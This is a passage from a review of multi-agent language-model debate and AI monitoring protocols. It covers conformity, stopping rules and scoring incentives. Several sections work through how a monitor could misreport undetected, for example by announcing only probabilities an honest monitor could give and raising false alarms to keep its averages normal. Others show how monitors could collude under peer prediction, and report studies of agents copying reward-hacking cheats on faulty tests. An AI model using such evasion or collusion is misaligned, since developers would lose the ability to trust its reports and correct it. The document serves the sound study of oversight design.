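To start debates with more varied answers, Zhu and colleagues draw ten answers and keep the five with the most distinct conclusions. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, but it also hides how common each answer was. If six of the ten answers are A and the others are B, C, D and E, the debate starts with one of each, and the agents can't tell that A was by far the most common. This may be why the method did worse than voting on the full MMLU test of general knowledge for both models. In ordinary debates, variety among the first answers was only weakly correlated with improvement (0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other).

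Confidence scores help if correct answers tend to have higher ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that under this assumption the expected belief in the correct answer rises over time. In the five-agent example, suppose the three correct answers each add 1.2 to the count and the two wrong ones each add 0.8. Each agent's belief in the correct answer then rises from 60% to about 65%, whereas with equal weights it would stay at 60%. Shi and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that language models may not meet the assumption about confidence scores without recalibration.

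Zhu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding agents for accurate confidence scores and for correct answers after reading others' scores. Agents trained with both rewards were about 2.5 points more accurate than a majority vote for each model. But the voters were untrained models, so some of this gain may come from the extra training. A better estimate of what confidence adds is the full method's lead over agents trained to choose among answers without the confidence reward, which was 2.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.3 for Llama3.1.

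Liu and colleagues add a term to the counting model for what an agent works out by itself after reading the other solutions. Suppose this critique adds one count, and on average 0.8 of it goes to the correct answer. In the first round of the example, the expected belief rises to

(3 + 0.8 + 3)/(5 + 1 + 5) = 61.8%.

The gain shrinks each round because the totals in the denominator keep growing. The agents' answers also become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. By Liu and colleagues' formula, five agents whose answers have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. They argue that this is why accuracy usually peaks after a few rounds and then falls, a pattern they found on three of their four benchmarks.

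After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after one round of debate. With standard training, debate lowered its score from 54.2% to 53.6%. Two of the four benchmarks are AIME mathematics contests with only 30 problems each, so the exact gains are uncertain. But the training helped all three models tested. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can learn to use other agents' reasoning.

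Yoa and colleagues' system begins with one agent, the leader. If the words of its final answer have high enough probabilities, the system stops there. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer, and the leader revises it and may consult other agents, one at a time. In tests on 2,000 answers, the leader was right 85.5% of the time when the least likely word of its answer had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 50%.

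The theory behind this system draws on work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who treat answers as independent evidence about an unobserved concept. In their model, a single answer that strongly fits the true concept can pull the others towards it, and debate can beat a vote. Yoa and colleagues show that their method's gain over a single agent is at least

P(leader unsure) × P(a consulted agent has the correct answer) × improvement when it does.

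For example, values of 20%, 50% and 40 points would give a gain of 4 points. This also assumes that talking to agents who are all wrong does not harm the leader on average, and experiments on conformity give reason to doubt that.

### Conformity and stubbornness

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials, on average across nine tasks. Asking them to reason first reduced this to 6.7%.

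A Bayesian listener would also give some weight to seven peers who agreed, so these figures don't by themselves show bad updating. The effect of group labels is harder to defend. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it and its peers all belonged to "Group Blue", the rate of conformity rose to 16.4%. When they told it the peers belonged to "Group Green" instead, the rate fell to 4.2%. The label gives no information about whether an answer is right, so a Bayesian who knew that would ignore it.

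A dissenting peer didn't reduce conformity in language models as it does in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, one ally who gave the correct answer cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct ally came from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. A monitor that correctly objects could therefore make the others hold to their error more firmly if the prompt labels it as an outsider. Reasoning removed most of these group effects. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed far more than the rest.

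Language models can also change their answers too rarely. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve copies of a model played the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. With GPT-4o, an average of only 0.7 to 1.0 votes changed per run, even when the prompt told the jurors to keep an open mind. With Llama-4-Scout, the average was 2.0 with the standard prompt and 6.0 with the open-minded one. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict.

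Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier training of GPT-4o on human feedback. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared only two models, which differ in many other ways, and had only three runs of each version. The jurors also had assigned personalities and biases, and in most runs an assigned first vote, so a model that kept its vote may have been playing its part. All the jurors had the full case file from the start, so none could learn new facts from the others.

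In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each group of judges had one human and two language models. The experimenters gave the two models opposite leanings. After a debate, accuracy rose from 84% to 99% for models that leaned toward the correct answer and from 22% to 33% for those that leaned toward the wrong one. The models lost these gains when the judges deliberated among themselves. The two models in a group agreed in 36.0% of cases before the debate and in 33.7% after the deliberation. The human judges improved during both the debate and the deliberation.

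Language models can also change their answers often without learning. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups tried to reach a target number together. People changed their numbers less as the group got closer, but language models kept switching throughout. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models could update in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but their updates became smaller and less accurate over long interactions. A monitor that updates well after one message might therefore update poorly after twenty.

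### Panels and debates among judges

Tests of AI judges are closer to monitoring, because the models assess someone else's output. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge gave inconsistent verdicts on two answers when their order was swapped. It compared panels of different models, which judged separately and pooled their verdicts, with debates among copies of one model in different roles.

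The panels were slightly more consistent than their best member. One panel of weaker models was inconsistent on 11.6% of easy pairs, compared with 13.3% for its best member alone. Debate raised Qwen3-4B's inconsistency from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. Changing the number of rounds, the roles or the order of speaking didn't bring it back down to that of a single judge.

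Debate seemed to help in one case, where Qwen3-30B's inconsistency on hard pairs fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. But the same model was inconsistent on only 41.3% of hard pairs in the paper's main test, which involved no debate, so the improvement may reflect an unusually poor baseline.

In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge, at 89.55%. The panels gained so little because their members shared most of their errors. Shared errors also left the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) with only about as much information as two independent votes. When the small judges in *SLMJury* debated, every group did 0.7 to 3.3 points worse than its strongest member would have done alone.

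## What happens when a monitor misreports?

One false report can lead two monitors to agree on the wrong probability without anything in the record of their messages showing the error. The theorem requires honesty because a listener can interpret a number only if it knows which number the speaker would announce in each state. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement protocols are for cooperative agents, because the protocols assume each agent reports its true belief in every message.

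A listener doesn't need honest reports if it knows the rule a monitor uses to produce them. If a monitor always halves its probability before reporting it, a listener that knows this can double the figure to recover the original estimate. Recalibration can correct a steady bias in the same way. Misreporting is dangerous when the monitor departs from the rule its listener assumes.

### One false report

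In the earlier nine-scenario case, honest monitors announce 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3 when the true scenario is 1, where the output is harmless. Suppose instead the true scenario is 4, where the output is harmful.

| Message | Honest reports | Monitor 1 lies in message 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from monitor 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, from monitor 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3, from monitor 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4, from monitor 2 | 1 | 1/3 |

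Monitor 1 starts out knowing that the scenario is 4, 5 or 6. When monitor 2 announces 1/2, monitor 1 rules out 5 and 6, so it is certain of harm and should announce 1. If it repeats 1/3 instead, monitor 2 concludes that the scenario can't be 4 and lowers its estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. The monitors now agree, and their record is identical to the one honest monitors would produce in scenario 1.

Monitor 2 has reasoned correctly, given what it believes about monitor 1. But it now gives the true scenario a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise it.

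To avoid detection, a misreporting monitor must announce a probability that an honest monitor could have announced. After the announcements of 1/3 and 1/2, an honest monitor 1 could announce only 1/3 or 1, so anyone who knew the partitions would have recognized a report of 40% as false.

A developer with records of many conversations has a better chance of detecting the problem. In conversations that begin with 1/3 and 1/2, monitor 1's next announcement should be 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, which averages to 1/2. If it never announces 1, the average is 1/3, and Hanson's forecasting test would detect this even if nobody knew which outputs were harmful. But monitor 1 could misreport and still keep the average at 1/2 by raising false alarms. It would announce 1/3 in scenario 4 and, when its evidence is {1, 2, 3}, announce 1 a third of the time. The developer would then need to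 check the outcomes, and would find that two thirds of the outputs monitor 1 had called certainly harmful were harmless.

### What a record can prove

The record of one conversation rarely proves dishonesty because, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed, honest Bayesians could have produced almost any finite sequence of reports. The record 80%, 10%, 60%, 60% looks like the work of at least one faulty monitor, but this prior explains it:

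| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 6 harmful, 4 harmless | 10 harmful |
| **Row 2** | 50 harmless | 200 harmful |

We can build this prior backwards, starting with a top-left corner that gives the final figure of 60% by itself. Adding 50 harmless cases below it lowers monitor 2's estimate, which is based on the column, to 10%. Adding harmful cases on the right then raises monitor 1's estimate to 80% in either row. If the true state is in the top-left corner, monitor 1's 80% gives monitor 2 no information, monitor 2's 10% rules out the second column, and monitor 1's 60% rules out the second row.

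The same result covers exchanges in which one monitor never changes its estimate, while the other's can change in any way. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call this a didactic dialogue, in which an expert leads a less informed partner to the answer. So a monitor that repeats 5% through a long exchange may be stubborn or dishonest, or it may know more than the other monitor.

Longer records help less than we might hope. Even an infinite record that fails Di Tillio and colleagues' test for a common prior can be explained by honest reporting, if we accept an explanation in which the conversation had zero probability.

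Di Tillio and colleagues also give a reason to expect honesty. If two agents each face a decision that depends only on whether the event is true, and they aren't competing, both benefit from sharing what they know. An agent that lied would distort the other's replies and so learn less from them. This argument is weaker for an agent with nothing left to learn, such as monitor 1 in scenario 4, which is already certain when it lies.

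### A true statement can do harm too

An outsider can also disrupt the exchange without lying. Polemarchakis gives an example in which a public authority announces something that both agents already know, and they learn less from each other as a result. We can restate it with the payload and the decoder, if there are now three possible keys and six equally likely combinations:

| | Decoder for key A | Decoder for key B | Decoder for key C |
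|---|---|---|---|
| **Payload in key A** | Harmful | Harmless | – |
| **Payload in key B** | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| **Payload in key C** | – | Harmless | – |

Both files use key A. Monitor 1 announces 50%. It would have announced 33% for key B and 0% for key C, so monitor 2 can tell that the payload uses key A and announces 100%.

Now suppose the agent under review first tells both monitors, truthfully, that neither file uses key C. Each monitor already knew this from its own file, but the statement makes it common knowledge, which leaves only the four combinations of A and B. Monitor 1 would then announce 50% whether its file uses A or B, so monitor 2 learns nothing, and both stay at 50% although the output is certainly harmful.

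### Paying for accurate reports

A developer can try to make honesty the most rewarding policy, for example by training monitors on a score that compares their reports with what turned out to be true. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, calls a scoring rule strictly proper if an agent maximises its expected score only by reporting its true expectation. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, subtracts the square of the error and is strictly proper.

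Suppose a monitor believes the probability of harm is 30%. If it reports r, its expected penalty is 0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r². The table compares this with a penalty equal to the unsquared error.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A monitor that believes the probability is 30% does best by reporting 30% if its penalty is the squared error. If its penalty is the absolute error, it does best by reporting 0%, as it would for any belief below 50%. A developer who used the absolute error would train monitors to exaggerate.

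If a monitor believes the probability is p and reports r, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so misreporting raises the expected error by the square of the gap between r and p. Reporting 20% instead of 30% adds only 0.01, which another incentive can easily outweigh. If the developer also penalized the monitor by 0.002 for each percentage point it reported, to discourage false alarms, its best report would be 10 points below its belief.

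### Paying for each revision

A monitor in a conversation reports more than once. Hanson's market scoring rule pays for each revision, and the payment is the new report's score minus the previous report's. These payments add up to the final score minus the starting one, so the total cost has a fixed limit. Companies including Ford and General Electric have used prediction markets that work this way. An agent that considers only its next payment will always report honestly. Ostrovsky notes that with such agents, the game becomes the 1982 exchange of probabilities.

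An agent that looks further ahead may do better by lying. Suppose, in the two-file example, that a payload in key A gives a 50.2% chance of harm, a payload in key B gives 50%, and the starting estimate is 50.1%. Both files use key A. If monitor 1 honestly announces 50.2%, it gains almost nothing, while monitor 2 infers the key, moves to 100%, and gains about 0.25.

Suppose that monitor 1 bluffs by announcing 50%, which lowers its score by a few millionths. Monitor 2 wrongly infers that the payload uses key B, concludes that the keys don't match, and announces 0%. Monitor 1 can then infer that the decoder uses key A, so it moves the estimate from 0% to 100%. Monitor 1 gains 1 from this move, and monitor 2 loses about 0.75.

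Even without bluffing, whichever monitor reveals its key first earns almost nothing and the other earns about 0.25, so each has an incentive to wait. If monitor 2 anticipated these incentives, it would stop taking monitor 1's reports at face value, and the exchange would be slower than it is with honest reports.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, worked out when agents report honestly under a logarithmic scoring rule. If the agents' evidence is independent given the truth, honest reporting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no agent could gain by changing its own. If the evidence is instead independent without conditioning on the truth, honest reporting isn't an equilibrium. In that case, even if agents can revise their estimates forever, no equilibrium reveals all their information in a finite number of revisions.

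Their proof for the first case calculates what the second agent can expect to earn:

profit = H(second agent's evidence | first report) − H(second agent's evidence | outcome).

H again denotes entropy. The first agent can't affect the second term, but it minimizes the first by revealing everything it knows, so honesty minimizes its rival's profit. When the evidence is unconditionally independent, the rival's profit is instead smallest if the first agent reveals nothing.

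The earlier figures for substitutes and complements show the same contrast, because under the quadratic rule the expected payment equals the value of the evidence. For two sensors that are each right 70% of the time, the first to report earns 0.040 and the second earns 0.029, so each earns more by reporting first. For the payload and the decoder, the first earns 0 and the second earns 0.250. If a developer assigns complementary evidence to different monitors, honest monitors can therefore stop at a false consensus, and monitors paid for revisions may have a reason to hold back.

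Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the payments as the conversation goes on. In every equilibrium with this discount, the estimates approach the pooled posterior, at a rate that depends on the discount and on how complementary the evidence is. The bluff over the two files shows why complementarity matters. Even if each payment were only 1% of the one before, monitor 1 would still gain by bluffing a trusting monitor 2, because it would lose so little by lying.

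### When strategic monitors still pool their evidence

Ostrovsky's main theorem is more encouraging. It doesn't require honest reports, and it holds for any number of agents and any strictly proper scoring rule, with or without a discount. It depends on a property called separability, which concerns how the answer relates to the agents' evidence.

Separability fails if there is some prior under which every monitor's estimate is always v, although the true answer isn't always v. The payload and decoder example isn't separable, because a prior with equal weights leaves both monitors' estimates at 50% whichever keys they find. Changing the weights slightly doesn't make it separable, because the definition considers every possible prior, including the one with equal weights.

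Suppose instead that harm requires a payload in one file and a trigger in the other. A monitor must estimate a 0% chance of harm if its file lacks the required payload or trigger. The estimates can therefore all be equal only if the prior already determines whether the output is harmful, so this case is separable. Another separable case is one where each monitor counts the suspicious signs in its own file and the output is harmful if the total passes a threshold.

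If the case is separable, the estimates converge to the answer that the pooled evidence supports in every equilibrium. To explain why, Ostrovsky imagines an observer who knows the agents' strategies but sees only their reports. The observer's beliefs form a martingale, so they converge. If they converged with two answers still possible, separability would guarantee that some agent could expect a profit from revising the estimate, and that this profit would not shrink towards zero. An agent that never took such a profit wouldn't be maximising its payoff, so the agents wouldn't be in equilibrium.

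The theorem is reassuring about how the conversation ends, but it allows infinitely many revisions and, unlike Aaronson's result, gives no limit on how many the agents need. It also requires the agents to understand one another's strategies well enough to be in equilibrium.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, found that separability no longer ensures that a market gathers all its traders' information if some traders have imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities, and are averse to that ambiguity. The starting estimate can then affect how much information the market gathers, even though the market maker who sets it has no information to contribute. An experiment with prediction markets confirmed both results. If monitors behaved like these traders, the developer's choice of starting estimate could change their final answer.

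### When nobody learns the truth

Scoring rules require someone to find out whether the output was harmful. Peer prediction scores each agent's report against another agent's report instead of the outcome. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) traces the method to Miller and colleagues (2005) and explains the intuition that truthful and informative answers are more useful for predicting what others will answer. The paper uses peer prediction to evaluate language models and finds that it resists deception.

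For example, under the prior of the reasoning monitor and the log monitor, the log contains a contact in 20% of the cases without a plan and 60% of the cases with one. If the reasoning monitor reports 20%, which means "no plan", the scoring system predicts a 20% chance that the log monitor will report a contact. If it reports 16%, which means "plan", the system predicts a 60% chance. The reasoning monitor's penalty is the squared error of that prediction.

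When there is no plan, the lie has an expected penalty of 0.32, twice the 0.16 for an honest report. Nobody had to find out whether the output was harmful.

This calculation assumes that the log monitor is honest. If the log monitor always reports a contact, the reasoning monitor does best by always reporting a plan. If the system scores the log monitor in the same way, the log monitor also does best by always reporting a contact when the reasoning monitor always reports a plan. Neither monitor then has to read anything. Compared with honest reporting, the reasoning monitor's average penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.16 and the log monitor's falls from about 0.21 to 0.06.

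A developer could try to prevent this by scoring the monitors over many outputs and subtracting the score their reports would earn for predicting reports on unrelated outputs. Monitors would then earn nothing extra for fixed reports. But this kind of peer prediction has no effect in the original example of the payload and decoder. One key gives no information about the other, so monitor 1 expects the same penalty whichever key it reports.

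### Advisers with their own aims

Payments may not outweigh the other goals a model has learned in training. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that the advisers' aims are misaligned and ask whether competition among the advisers can protect the user.

They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's own payoff. Their example is a doctor who consults several AI models, each of which favours good treatments but also one company's drugs. If every company has its own model, the commercial biases cancel in the average.

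The same can happen with two monitors that advise a developer on whether to block an output. Suppose each gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision, but one also gets 0.5 whenever the developer blocks, and the other gets 0.5 whenever the developer allows. Whether the developer blocks or allows, the average of their payoffs is the payoff for correctness plus 0.25, so ε is 0.

Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user then does almost as well as they would with one perfectly aligned adviser.

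1. Suppose one adviser switched to the policy that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could ignore all the others, so the user's expected payoff would be at least U, the amount an aligned adviser would provide.
2. In equilibrium, no adviser can gain by switching.
3. If the outcome of a switch is the same whichever adviser makes it, the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs must be at least as high in equilibrium as after a switch.
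4. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's payoff both times. The user therefore gets at least U − 2ε.

The condition in step 3 holds if an aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action. This condition is easier to meet in the model than in most monitoring systems, because all the advisers have the same evidence and any one of them could replace the rest. The reasoning monitor, for example, can't make up for a dishonest log monitor if it hasn't read the log. The user must also know each adviser's policy in advance.

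Competition between monitors helps much less if they are biased in the same direction. If both monitors gained 0.5 whenever the developer allowed an output, ε would be 0.25, and the guarantee would fall by 0.5, half the value of a correct decision.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the biases of language models might cancel out. They wrote a prompt for judging ethical scenarios and had a model reword it 100 times. Across 1,000 scenarios, the best weighted mixture of the reworded prompts matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single reworded prompt did. Mixtures of models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than individual models did. These tests support the assumption about averages, but rewording a prompt probably produces more varied errors than a shared training method would.

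*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single adviser that knows the truth about several yes-or-no questions and wants the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. The user knows the adviser's policy and wants to answer correctly.

Suppose the adviser wants a developer to allow outputs, and 70 of every 100 outputs under review are harmful. The adviser recommends "allow" for all 30 harmless outputs and for 30 of the harmful ones. An output with this recommendation is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, so the developer has no reason to reject the advice. If the developer follows it, it allows 60 outputs and blocks 40. It makes the right decision on the 30 harmless outputs it allows and the 40 harmful ones it blocks. That is 70 right decisions, the same number as if it had blocked everything.

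Yachbes and Tardos prove that the adviser's best policy removes at most half of the errors the user would make without advice. If the user would get 7 decisions out of 10 right from the prior alone, it can expect at most 8.5 with the adviser. Since anyone can get half the answers right on average, the adviser never raises the expected number of right answers by more than 50%. In their best example, which has six questions, the increase is about 26%. When the questions are independent of each other, the user gains nothing.

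### Misreporting that spreads

Relying on honest monitors to outnumber any that misreport works best if the monitors fail independently, and there is evidence that AI agents in a group may not. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see one another's work. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at the test and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task.

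When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying could make a majority vote much less reliable. If five monitors each misreport 7% of the time, independently, at least three misreport together in about 0.3% of cases. If the other four can see the first misreport and each copies it 94% of the time, this rises to about 30%.

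Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat hadn't been labelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was already marked as accepted.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. It rose to 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while other agents cheated 2% of the time. That difference may partly arise because agents in the same network worked on the same problem, and some problems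 may be easier to cheat on. On the next problem, every agent followed the rule.

The results varied greatly between models. When the models could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed group of monitors might therefore stop a misreport from spreading, though Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

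All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates may not carry over to monitors. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it may act as permission and because it gives them a working method. Monitors that exchange only probabilities would have no method to copy. Permission could still matter, because 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, even though they had not seen another agent cheat.

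## When should a monitoring protocol stop the exchange?

Panels of language models that assess the same work usually stop after one to three rounds, although the worst-case limits allow hundreds. By then the models mostly agree, but there is little evidence that later rounds bring them closer to human experts' assessments.

### How many rounds do panels use?

In *CollabEval*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had panels of three older language models score 1,600 machine-written news summaries for relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency. Each model first gave a score from 1 to 5, a confidence level and a justification, without seeing the other models' answers. If the scores differed, the models discussed them for up to three rounds, and a stronger model decided any case they couldn't settle. The panels averaged 2.1 to 2.3 rounds, depending on which of the four qualities they were scoring,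 and about 1.5 rounds when they only had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

The extra rounds changed accuracy very little. For relevance, the panel's score matched the human one for 49.4% of summaries after one round of discussion, 49.5% after two and 48.5% after three. The drop in the third round is 16 summaries and could easily be chance. Claude 3 Sonnet alone scored 47.7%, so the panel already had its small advantage after one round. For consistency, the panel scored 48.2%, worse than Mistral Large alone at 55.9%.

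*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) allowed only one revision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 graded transcripts of oral exams taken at New York University by 36 students in fall 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Each model scored five skills from 0 to 4 and quoted the transcript in support. It then read the other two models' complete assessments, labeled "Peer 1" and "Peer 2", and revised its own. Krippendorff's α, in the last row below, measures agreement after allowing for chance, and 0.80 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

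| | Fall, before | Fall, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores differed by 2 points or more | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The models may have revised individual scores for good reasons, but their average scores are no evidence that they reasoned their way to agreement. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think they did, because the models cited the transcript when they changed a score and because Gemini, the most lenient, moved furthest. But the outlier also moves furthest when every model simply moves towards the average of the others. In the fall, the mean totals out of 20 started at 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude. If each model had moved 44% of the way towards the average of the other two, the changes would have been −1.3, +0.4 and +0.9. The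 actual changes were −1.3, +0.3 and +0.9, and the mean of all three stayed at 14.3.

The longest exchanges come from *AI Consilium*, in which Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had language models give second opinions on 190 published hospital cases. For each case, one model played up to five medical specialists, who wrote separate opinions. The model then merged these into a report, and the specialists voted on whether to accept it. If any voted no, a moderator could revise the report and hold another vote, up to five rounds.

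These 3,040 exchanges covered eight models and two report formats. The specialists were unanimous in the first round in 39.6% of them, by the second round in 84.7%, and eventually in 97.8%. Only 15% went beyond two rounds, and most of the fourth and fifth rounds came from two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. In exchanges that continued, 7% of the specialists who voted yes in the first round switched to no in the second, and 30% of those who voted yes in the third switched to no in the fourth.

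Reports that took one round averaged 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.42 for two rounds and 2.44 for three or more. This doesn't show that extra rounds made the reports worse, because GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the best reports and needed the fewest rounds, produced about a quarter of the one-round reports but took part in only an eighth of the exchanges. The cases that took more rounds were no more complex than the others, so the number of rounds seems to have depended more on the model than on the case.

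### Agreement with people

The scores in that comparison came from an AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which Bokov and colleagues had adjusted to match physicians' ratings. On ratings held back for testing, the judge was off by an average of 0.78 points on the scale from 0 to 3, and by 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. The difference of about 0.1 between short and long exchanges is therefore weak evidence of how physicians would have rated them.

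In the oral exams, the instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 fall students. The instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, so Gemini, the model that moved furthest, was moving away from the instructor's grades. After reading the evidence cited by the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. The stricter models may have been right or just persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal and say a proper test would need experts to regrade the exams without seeing the models' scores.

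AI judges can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a procedure that rewrites the parts of the scoring instructions that five AI judges disagree about. On news summaries, it raised agreement among the judges (α) by 0.069 but did not bring their scores closer to those of human annotators.

The result also depends on which people the developer chooses for comparison. The news summaries that Qian and colleagues used have ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Qian and colleagues describe all eight raters as experts, so their accuracy figures may partly measure agreement with the crowdworkers.

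### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, whatever the monitors report. A developer needs past cases with known answers to choose the number, and the best number varies between tasks. Stopping too early or too late can reduce accuracy. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three models proposed answers and voted on one another's. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the accuracy of the study's smaller models peaked at 82.5% in round six and fell to 79.2% in round seven.

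Another rule stops the exchange when a round repeats the previous one. Qian and colleagues used this rule alongside their three-round limit. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a similar rule in a task much like monitoring, where a critic argues that an output is unsafe and a defender responds. The debate can end when both put the output in the same risk band or when their turns become repetitive. A judge then gives the final score.

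This kind of rule can easily stop an exchange too early, because reports sometimes stay the same for a while before they change. This would happen in the nine-scenario case if both monitors reported at once. With real language models, a repeated answer may more often mean that the discussion is stuck. Bokov and colleagues' moderator could also end an exchange if it found that no substantive change was needed, but it did so in only 25 of the 3,040 exchanges.

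A developer can instead stop the exchange once enough monitors agree. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, compared a majority rule and a unanimity rule with one based on entropy, which is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents that give answer i. The debate stops when H falls below H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n)), where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy if every possible answer were equally common.

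For a choice between "harmful" and "harmless", H_max is 1 bit. With three monitors, the threshold is 0.34 bits and a two-to-one split has 0.92 bits, so the exchange can stop only if all three agree. With seven monitors, the threshold rises to 0.62 bits. A six-to-one split has 0.59 bits and stops the exchange, but a five-to-two split has 0.86 bits and doesn't. The rule is looser when there are more possible answers. With seven monitors and ten options, a three-two-two split stops the exchange even though no answer has a majority.

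These rules would let the exchange continue while the agents disagree, but would also end it if the agents agreed early on a wrong answer. In Bedaywi and colleagues' example, the agents agree on a wrong answer for 39 rounds, and these rules would stop them after the first.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It adds up evidence from successive rounds:

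1. After each round, a judge model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' positions match.
2. The developer has used past debates to estimate how likely each score is when the agents have usefully converged and when they haven't.
3. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is added to a running total.
4. The debate stops with "consensus" if the total reaches 2.94 and with "no consensus" if it reaches −2.94. If it reaches neither, the debate stops after eight rounds.

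The thresholds are ±log(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.94, chosen for a target error rate of 5% in each direction. In one of Morandi's simulated settings, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the running total and stops the debate immediately. A score of 0.65 adds only 1.50, so stopping takes two such scores in a row. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, which ends the debate without a consensus.

The test treats every round's score as new evidence. If two monitors kept repeating the same conflicting estimates, the judge would probably keep giving the same low score, and the total would soon reach "no consensus" even if one more message would have brought them to agreement. Early agreement on a wrong answer would also stop the debate, as it would under the entropy rule.

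A trained moderator can read the debaters' arguments as well as their positions when deciding whether to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to read the question and the debaters' latest responses, then reply either "continue" or "stop" with a final answer. The model learns when to stop instead of using a preset threshold, though the debate is limited to five rounds. Training rewarded it for stopping when at least one debater had the correct answer, for continuing when none did, and for getting the final answer right.

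That reward would need changing for monitors. When two monitors give different verdicts on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the reward would train the moderator to stop whenever they disagreed. The moderator also receives only the latest round, so it can't distinguish a report that has just changed from one that has stayed the same for several rounds.

The table shows what the adaptive rules saved and what they cost in accuracy.

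| Rule | Test | Length of the exchange | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
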